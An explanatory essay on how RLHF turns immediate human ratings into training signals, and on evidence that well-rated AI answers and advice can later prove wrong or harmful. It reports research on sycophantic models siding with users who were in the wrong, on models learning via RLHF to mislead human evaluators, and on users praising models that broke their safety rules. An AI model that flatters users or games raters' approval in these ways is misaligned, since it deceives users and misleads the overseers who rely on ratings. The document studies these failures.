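# Immediate impressions and later consequences in ratings of AI responses

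## How a response is rated before anyone acts on it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in September 2026, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 before any further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, executive orders and the numbering of calendar years.

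Developers turn such a model into an assistant through several further stages of training. In one of these, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read responses and mark the ones they prefer, and developers then train the model to produce more responses like those. Developers use RLHF because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

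Raters judge a response as a piece of text, without having followed its advice or plan. This judgement, made before anyone acts on the response, is an immediate rating. The outcome is what happens after the user acts on it. Training uses immediate ratings, so it matters a good deal to users how well those ratings predict outcomes.

### From two responses to a training signal

Suppose a user asks what to do about a washing machine that leaves a puddle on her floor. The model produces two responses. Response A is short and confident. It says that the door seal is dirty and that wiping it with bleach and vinegar will stop the leak. If the leak comes back, it advises her to put up with it until the November sales and buy a new machine then. Response B asks whether the puddle appears while the machine fills or while it drains, explains what each would mean, and warns that one of them needs a technician.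 A rater reads both and picks A. The two responses to this prompt, with a label showing which one the rater preferred, make up a preference pair.

Lambert describes rating screens with five-point and eight-point scales, which let people record how strongly they prefer one response, but in the early work he cites, developers still reduced the answer to a plain A or B label before training. That label is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only the better of those on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

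Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), showed people pairs of short clips of a program at work, for instance playing an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of written instructions, and later recipes started from their version. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are fairly noisy even as a record of opinion.

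The assistant writes far more responses during training than people could ever read, so developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This is the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

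Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ are the scores the reward model gives them. The term $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater who sees this prompt prefers the first response to the second. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

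The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and adding ten points to every response's score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

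Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. For each pair they compute a penalty, $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the penalty is about 1.31, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the raters whose data they were trained on, and about 70% of those made by other raters.

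The formula includes a prompt and two responses, but no term for what the user did next or what happened as a result. If raters liked response A for its confidence, the reward model will tend to score other confident responses highly too.

Two common methods train the assistant on these preferences. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) scores the assistant's responses with the reward model and gradually adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the preference pairs, so that it favours the chosen responses over the rejected ones. In the PPO set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, the exchange ends as soon as the reward model has scored the response, so no later event can revise the score.

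Ordinary users also rate responses, usually by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Each rating applies to a single response, so it does not produce a preference pair, though Lambert notes that some training algorithms can use such ratings directly. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it looks at these ratings, among other measures, when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users, and that an April 2025 update also added thumbs data from ChatGPT to training as an extra reward signal.

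### Where the rating falls in time

For the washing machine, the order of events is as follows:

1. **Reading.** Someone reads the two responses.
2. **Rating.** The rater picks response A. *The immediate rating falls here, and training needs nothing further.*
3. **Acting.** The user cleans the seal, or doesn't.
4. **Consequence.** The leak stops or it carries on, perhaps weeks later.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make the same distinction mathematically. They divide events into an interaction phase, which ends at time *k*, and an acting phase, from *k* to *k + N*, when the user's benefit accrues. Raters usually give their rating at the end of the interaction phase, so they have to predict everything that happens afterward. Rating at that point also rewards responses that raise expectations the outcome doesn't meet.

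A contractor hired to rate responses doesn't act on them, because he doesn't have the problem described in the prompt. He reads the responses, chooses one and moves on to the next prompt. A user who clicks thumbs up or down does eventually act, but Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that developers often collect feedback before users have acted on a response, verified its claims or met its consequences. Some users presumably try an answer first and rate it afterwards. Theirs are delayed ratings, which people make after acting and seeing something of the result. A developer who looks only at the count of thumbs can't distinguish these ratings from the rest.

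### Why a rater can miss a flaw

Response A has three flaws, and the rater had a different reason for missing each of them.

The cleaning recipe combined bleach and vinegar, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. The rater could have found this in a one-minute search, but nobody checked. A rater with more time, a search tool or some knowledge of chemistry would have caught the mistake before any user tried the recipe.

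The diagnosis is wrong for another reason. The user fitted a new door seal last month and did not think to mention it, so a dirty seal is an unlikely cause. The user already knows about the new seal on the day of the rating, but the rater does not. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Their contractors had not written the users' prompts, so they could misjudge what a user wanted. People who rate their own conversations can also lack information they need. In the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues built, the chatbot has a full table of product features and the customer does not, so a customer who reads that a television has 8K resolution cannot tell whether it does. Asking the user a question or checking the product table could supply the missing information in such cases.

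The plan to hold out until November is harder to rate. Whether it was good advice depends on how long the machine lasts, what the sales bring, and whether the user mops up after each wash or lets the water into the floorboards. None of this has happened when the rater chooses, so even a well-informed rater can only estimate the odds, though a good estimate is still useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI met this difficulty early. They first asked their contractors to mark responses as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, several of which a contractor could answer from the page, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

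Of the three flaws, only the one in the November plan can't be found without waiting. Waiting would probably expose the other two as well, since the user would smell the chlorine and find the floor still wet, but only after acting on bad advice that a search or a question could have caught. This distinction also matters when reading the evidence on ratings, because a rater who approved an answer that later proved wrong may have been in a hurry rather than rating too early.

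### What human ratings do in training today

In 2022 this kind of training relied mainly on human ratings. It now also uses several other signals, which Lambert describes. With AI feedback, a language model compares the responses instead of a person. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, gives the judging model a principle from a written list, the constitution, and asks which response fits it better. For some prompts, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model applies one by one. When a program can check an answer, such as the result of a sum, developers can reward the model for being right without relying on a person's or a model's opinion. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

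Published recipes combine these signals. Tülu 3, an open 2024 recipe that Lambert worked on, used about a million preference pairs, followed by a small final stage with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained R1, a step-by-step reasoning model, mainly with verifiable rewards and added reward models for general preferences in the last round. The preference pairs in such recipes don't have to come from people.

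The large American laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text, which could mean human or machine preferences. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that training now often includes synthetic data generated from constitutions or similar specifications, that human feedback still has a central role, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that the signals it uses to train its models include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and conceded that in one update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), from Google, write in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current methods rely heavily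 on conversational ratings, pairwise comparisons and other signs of immediate satisfaction. Their paper argues for change across the field, so it may not describe how Google trains its own models.

None of these documents gives the proportions of human and AI preference data. Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown and that leading laboratories regard their human data as a competitive advantage, which may explain why they don't disclose the mix. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but can repeat the same bias in every pair. He expects developers with large operations to keep using both.

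Replacing the human rater with a model does not by itself make the rating happen later. A model that compares two responses to the washing-machine question has also only read them, so Liang and colleagues count AI feedback among the methods that work without hindsight. Rubrics mostly have the same limit. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria include the number of artefacts, the spread of cultures and the clarity of the prose, and a judge could apply nearly all of them without knowing whether the museum could borrow any of the objects. Verifiable rewards go further, because a program checks the answer rather than forming an impression of it. But the program needs something it can test during training, and it cannot test a user's decision to keep a leaking machine until November.

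## How often well-rated answers later prove wrong or harmful

When no program can check an answer, training relies on someone's approval of it. A developer would then want to know the conditional error rate, which is the proportion of answers raters approved that turn out to be wrong. This differs from the model's overall error rate, which counts every answer, approved or not. A model could be wrong 30% of the time, and almost all of its approved answers could still be correct if raters caught most of the mistakes.

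### Working out the rate

If a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, they approve 630 right answers and 180 wrong ones. About 22% of the 810 approved answers are therefore wrong.

Now suppose the model becomes more persuasive but no more accurate, and raters approve 80% of its wrong answers, or 240 instead of 180. Total approval rises from 81% to 87%, while the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 22% to 28%. A developer who tracked only total approval would think the model had improved.

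The general formula is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{f(1-a)}{f(1-a) + t\,a}$$

where $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $t$ is the share of right answers that raters approve, and $f$ is the rater false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured $f$ directly by giving evaluators answers whose correctness was already known, and found that it rose after RLHF.

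If raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, so that $f = t$, the formula reduces to $1-a$, the overall error rate, and their approval carries no information about correctness. Readers can check any study for this by comparing the error rate among approved answers with the error rate among all the answers raters saw.

The result also depends heavily on accuracy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) audited 980 first answers, from 14 models on 70 factual questions. Two language models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, judged 95.5% and 96.6% of them correct, and a manual check of 50 answers was consistent with that. At 96% accuracy, if people approved 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, just under 3% of approved answers would be wrong. But nobody rated those 980 answers, so these approval rates are assumed. The few mistakes that a strong model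 still makes may also be harder to spot. The audit covered only factual questions, because explanations and advice have no single correct answer to check against, so it would have excluded the question about the leaking washing machine.

### Answers that experts checked

Few studies have both a rating and an independent check of the same answer. In an early one, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They compared each answer with the accepted human one and with documentation, and counted it as wrong if it contained any factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error. By that strict standard, 52% were wrong. Many of the errors came from misreading the question. For example, when someone asked why the file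 upload area on a web page did not work, ChatGPT suggested checking file paths, but the problem was in the page's HTML.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged some of these answers alongside the accepted human ones. They had 20 minutes each and could run the code and search the documentation. They produced 56 pairs of ratings. They failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

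The 77% error rate among the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred comes from a very small set of questions. The programmers worked from a random sample of eight, and ChatGPT had answered five of those incorrectly. If they saw all eight about equally often, about 62% of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong, so their preferences did not filter out mistakes. They preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times (35% of 56 choices), which is too few to conclude that they favoured wrong answers. On average, they rated the human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21. Seven of the twelve participants said that clear, thorough explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, though Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing the errors.

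Readers of medical answers had less information to judge them by. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed".

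Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, with a yes, a maybe or a no. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Low accuracy did not necessarily mean wrong, since an answer with three maybes and a yes was classed as low. The physicians may also have been harsh. Three of them later graded the human doctors' answers, knowing which were which, and gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy. Other physicians, who did not know the source, gave the two sets of answers marks that did not differ significantly.

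In the experiment most directly relevant to ratings, 96 members of the public each read ten questions and answers, without being told who wrote the answers, and judged whether each answer was valid. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of doctors' answers. If low accuracy counts as wrong, the raters' false positive rate was 87%. The experiment showed equal numbers of high- and low-accuracy AI answers, but the original mix was 56% high and 44% low. With that mix, about 42% of the AI answers that readers called valid would be low accuracy, only slightly below the 44% among all the AI answers.

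### Votes and chat logs

Much larger collections of ratings exist, but they rarely record whether the answers were correct. Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, shows users two anonymous responses and asks which they prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 of its decisive votes, across 116 models, and notes that the resulting rankings measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy.

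*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) related people's votes on AI responses to whether the responses' citations supported their claims. Over seven weeks, the researchers collected 12,652 votes on pairs of responses from models, most of which could search the web and cite what they found. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model split the responses into claims and checked whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices.

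Voters favoured extra citations about as much when the cited page was irrelevant to the claim (a coefficient of 0.27) as when it supported the claim (0.29). On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit lead in either kind would raise a response's chance of winning an otherwise even vote to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and responses with many citations may differ in other ways that voters liked. A claim with an irrelevant link beside it may also be true. The study therefore points to something that can raise a rating without adding support, but it doesn't measure what share of winning responses were wrong.

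For the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers at a time from 21 models from late 2023, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) fact-checked 50 PRISM conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had errors. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Twelve conversations are too few to estimate how often well-rated answers are wrong.

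Ordinary chat logs usually have no ratings, so researchers look at whether users object. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the assistant had taken a correct position. When the assistant agreed with the user, 12.2% of real users pushed back if the user had been wrong and 7.2% if the user had been right. When it disagreed, 23.8% pushed back if its objection was mistaken and 19.3% if it was sound. Users objected somewhat more when the assistant was wrong, but much more when it contradicted them. The correctness labels are uncertain, because a second model that judged 150 of the disagreements agreed only moderately with the first. By its labels, users pushed back against 27% of mistaken objections and 14% of sound ones, a wider gap than the first model's labels showed. Silence is also weak evidence of approval, since a user who says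 nothing may have just closed the window.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided the labelling problem by fixing correctness in advance. Their participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants weren't told the correct answers, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. People could learn to distrust a bad assistant, but they needed to find out whether its answers were right. The questions were deliberately hard (undergraduates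 in a preliminary test got 47% right when choosing between two options), so people may resist wrong answers better on familiar topics.

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked students to report on their own ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, using a browser extension. Each report included a satisfaction score and a note on whether the exchange had met the student's expectations. Across 194 usable conversations from 25 students, average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, and the researchers classed 23.1% of the conversations as failures. They recorded a failure only when the student's note or score indicated one, so some of the failures may be the conversations with low scores. The two figures therefore don't show how often well-rated conversations failed. A conversation that produced a wrong answer would also count as a success if the student was satisfied and didn't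 notice the error.

### Why the rates do not combine

The table sets out what each percentage is a share of.

| Study | Starting point | Result | Who decided what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Wrong ChatGPT answers shown to programmers | 39% went unrecognised | The researchers |
| Kabir and colleagues | ChatGPT answers that programmers preferred to human ones | 77% were wrong | The researchers |
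| Shekar and colleagues | Low-accuracy medical answers shown to the public | 87% passed as valid | Four physicians |
| Shekar and colleagues, adjusted to the original mix | AI medical answers that readers called valid | About 42% were low accuracy | Four physicians |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Conversations containing factual claims | 9 of 12 had errors | The researchers |
| *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* | Replies agreeing with a mistaken user | 12% met pushback | A language model |
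| Jones and colleagues | Conversations with an always-wrong assistant, without feedback | 48% persuaded the participant | Fixed in advance |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Conversations that students chose to report | 23% failed | The students |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | All first answers to 70 factual questions | About 4% were wrong | Two language models |

Only the 77% and the 42% are percentages of answers that people had approved. The 39% and the 87% are percentages of bad answers that people approved. Calculating how often approved answers are bad from either of these also requires the model's accuracy and the approval rate for good answers. The two kinds of percentage can differ widely even within one study, since the 39% and the 77% came from the same twelve programmers.

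Converting every figure to the same form would not make them comparable, because the studies define a bad answer differently. A programming answer could count as bad for a single misused term, while a medical answer could count as bad because three doctors doubted it. The raters' circumstances also differed. Programmers could run the code, whereas readers of medical answers judged situations that were not their own. The models range from GPT-3 to systems from 2026, and accuracy on factual questions has improved a great deal in that time. An average of these percentages would therefore not describe any particular assistant or group of users.

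### From a wrong answer to a harmful outcome

Apart from the students' own reports, all of these figures come from checking the answers or setting them in advance, but harm depends on what happens after an answer is given. A patient who took GPT-3's suggestion about lung surgery to a surgeon would presumably hear that it was mistaken before anyone operated. An accurate answer can still do damage, for instance if washing machines are cheaper in November but the leak has ruined the floor by then.

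Of the 810 approved answers discussed earlier, 180 (22%) were wrong. If half of the users who received a wrong answer acted on it, and one in ten of those came to harm, nine people would be harmed, about 1% of all those who approved an answer. These two proportions are invented, and an expert can't determine either one by reviewing the text. If the harms were serious, they could matter more than all the harmless mistakes together. Shekar and colleagues asked readers to imagine being the patient and rate how likely they were to follow the advice. The averages did not differ significantly (4.00 out of 5 for high-accuracy answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy ones), but the readers had no real illness to treat.

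No published study appears to have taken a representative sample of rated answers and followed up with the users to see what happened. Ojewale and colleagues write that no existing infrastructure routinely connects conversations to outcomes as users define them. The BITE study collected later ratings from its users, but its sample was not representative. Sharma and colleagues worked from conversation transcripts when they compared users' ratings with signs of disempowerment.

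*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined 109 conversations from two public chat logs and found that positive feedback was rare. In one log, from a site where people go to test models, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and the users were pleased that it had complied. Following up only the users who left praise would therefore not be enough. A representative study would need to sample from everyone who received an answer, including those who never rated it, and contact them after they had had time to act. It would also need evidence of the outcome besides the user's opinion, because a person who took bad advice may not yet know that it was bad.

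## Advice that pleases when read and fails when followed

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his sister stopped speaking to him after he left her birthday dinner early, and asks whether he did anything wrong. One response says that he was right to look after himself and that she is overreacting. Another says that leaving may have hurt her, asks whether he told her he was going, and suggests calling her.

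A hired rater has only the man's account and doesn't hear from his sister, who might add that he left during her speech. If the man rates the response himself, he knows more than a hired rater would, but the response flatters him and he feels better as soon as he reads it. Any harm comes weeks later, if the quarrel continues, and part of it falls on his sister, who never saw the conversation.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. One obstacle they describe is credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions produced a later result. If the man and his sister are still not speaking at Christmas, he may have had fifty conversations with the assistant and several with his mother. A developer who heard about the quarrel could not tell which reply had contributed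 to it. Developers train on the man's reaction to each reply because it is available immediately. Anderson and colleagues add that developers mostly measure satisfaction one user at a time, which leaves out the effects on everyone else.

### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, and open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Sycophancy here means affirming the user excessively, even when the user is in the wrong.

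The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first had 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the community had voted that the poster did. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model then judged whether each response explicitly affirmed the user's action, explicitly declined to, or did neither.

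On the advice requests, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The models sided with the poster on 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed the action in 47% of the harmful statements. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47. It therefore seems to be a gap in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87% on the advice requests.

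These rates cover only responses that took a clear side. The median model did so for 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so most replies were left out. The human figure for the Reddit posts is also 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the verdict had gone against the poster. The 51% is still striking, because Reddit's voters had read the same one-sided accounts as the models and found against the poster, so a one-sided account does not force a reader to agree with it.

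In one case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to the top-voted human answer, parks omit bins so that visitors will take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered no, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

### What affirming replies do to an apology

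Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas taken from Reddit, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or disapproved of it. The researchers also varied the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) in the first experiment and its supposed writer (a person or an AI) in the second. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an affirming or a disapproving model over eight rounds of live chat.

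The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
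| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the affirming replies higher and were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour after reading them. In the live chats, they were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the affirming model more, and many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Training a model on these quality ratings would teach it to affirm users.

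The experiments do not show that any relationship suffered. Participants stated their intentions minutes after the chat, and people often fail to do what they intend, or change their minds and apologise later. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. In the disapproving condition, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the affirming condition. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than marking a scale, but the paper does not report what any recipient thought of the letters.

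It is also unclear who owed an apology in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. Reddit voters had judged the imagined dilemmas, but the researchers had only the participant's account of each real conflict. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, and a disapproving model may have led them to apologize unnecessarily.

The comparison has another weakness, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as mild approval. The difference between the groups could therefore come partly from disapproval making people more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare an affirming model with a neutral one, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming model did not make participants blame the other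 person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologise, so this result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that affirmation alone may have a smaller effect than the difference between their groups.

### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study with 1,364 participants. They assigned each person to an affirming, neutral or challenging model, or to no model. Those with a model discussed a personal topic with it every other day for three weeks and answered questions after each session.

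After their sessions, the affirming group felt better and more understood than the other two groups, found the conversations more helpful, and intended more strongly to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, however, they reported being slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people. They showed no gain in intellectual humility and did not feel better understood by the people around them.

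This is closer to the evidence a developer would need, because the researchers collected both immediate ratings and a later measure, and the two gave opposite results. But the later difference is small, at about a fifth of a point. The researchers preregistered the later measure, social satisfaction, as exploratory. It is also self-reported, and it doesn't measure whether any particular piece of advice turned out well.

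In a separate study, 500 people had short conversations with all three models, unlabeled, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The affirming model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Asking only which model people prefer would combine these two reasons into one number.

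### How users rate disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, rather than conversations set up for an experiment. They wanted to know how often a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user's values are. Examples include Claude confirming that a user's neighbours are spying on him, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing every message in a courtship word for word.

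To protect privacy, models read the conversations instead of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. When checked against human labels, over 95% of its grades were within one level. A conversation that people would call mild could therefore still be graded moderate, and the analysis of ratings groups moderate conversations with severe ones.

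Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was more common when people sought personal advice. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential and similar across subject areas.

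The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who come for reassurance may also rate generously in general. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been praising some other part of it. Still, the finding shows that users did not, on the whole, mark these conversations down.

#### Ratings after the user has acted

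Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. In the December sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% (about 720) and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many later expressed regret, in words like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These phrases come from model-written summaries and may not be anyone's exact words.

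In the rated conversations, the share of thumbs up was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs, but above average when they had adopted a false belief.

The low ratings can't establish that people change their minds after acting, because nobody rated the same conversation twice. The classifier also identified harmful actions partly by signs of regret, so the users it selected were bound to be unhappy. Someone who sent a drafted message and was delighted with the reply would not be in that group. Signs of regret appear only when users return to the same conversation to express it, and many people who regret following advice never do. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their rates as a likely lower bound, and the logs can't show what proportion of people who followed advice came to regret it.

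The high ratings from users with false beliefs are a bigger problem for any plan to collect ratings later. Some of these users had acted on their beliefs by ending relationships, cancelling subscriptions or sending confrontational messages. Most of them still held those beliefs, so they would presumably have given another favourable rating if asked again after acting.

#### What a reward model prefers

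Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, favours disempowering replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which scores N replies with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the result.

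If the reward model scored disempowering replies higher than others, they should be selected more often as N grows. Their frequency didn't rise substantially or fall much, so this reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, scored them roughly the same as other replies.

That result is milder than the thumbs data would suggest, perhaps because the reward model was trained on more than users' approval. But the prompts were artificial, and the model that labelled replies as disempowering sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. This inconsistency could hide a real preference in either direction. The result also comes from a single reward model. A developer who added raw thumbs data to training, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, could get a different result.

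### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for a trial described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship question with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, after they had had time to act on any advice.

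By then, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice reported following it. The chatbot also made suggestions to those who had talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them reported following these. Some people may say yes to such a question whatever they did, so the 16-point gap is a better measure of the influence of personal advice than the 75.6% alone. Nobody checked what participants had done. Those who had received high-stakes advice reported following it in more than 60% of cases, and Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that people followed advice less as the stakes rose.

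Following the advice brought no measurable advantage. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower than the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. At the follow-up, the researchers detected no difference between the groups. People who had followed advice reported better well-being than those who had not, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies and advice about personal problems. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

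The trial shows that a high rate of following advice is poor evidence that the advice helped. It does not show that the advice was bad. Every group had a conversation, so the trial can't determine whether advice from GPT-4o is better than nothing. Two or three weeks is also short for a career change, and one repaired friendship might barely change a broad well-being score. The researchers had added a filter to replace potentially harmful replies, but they judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful.

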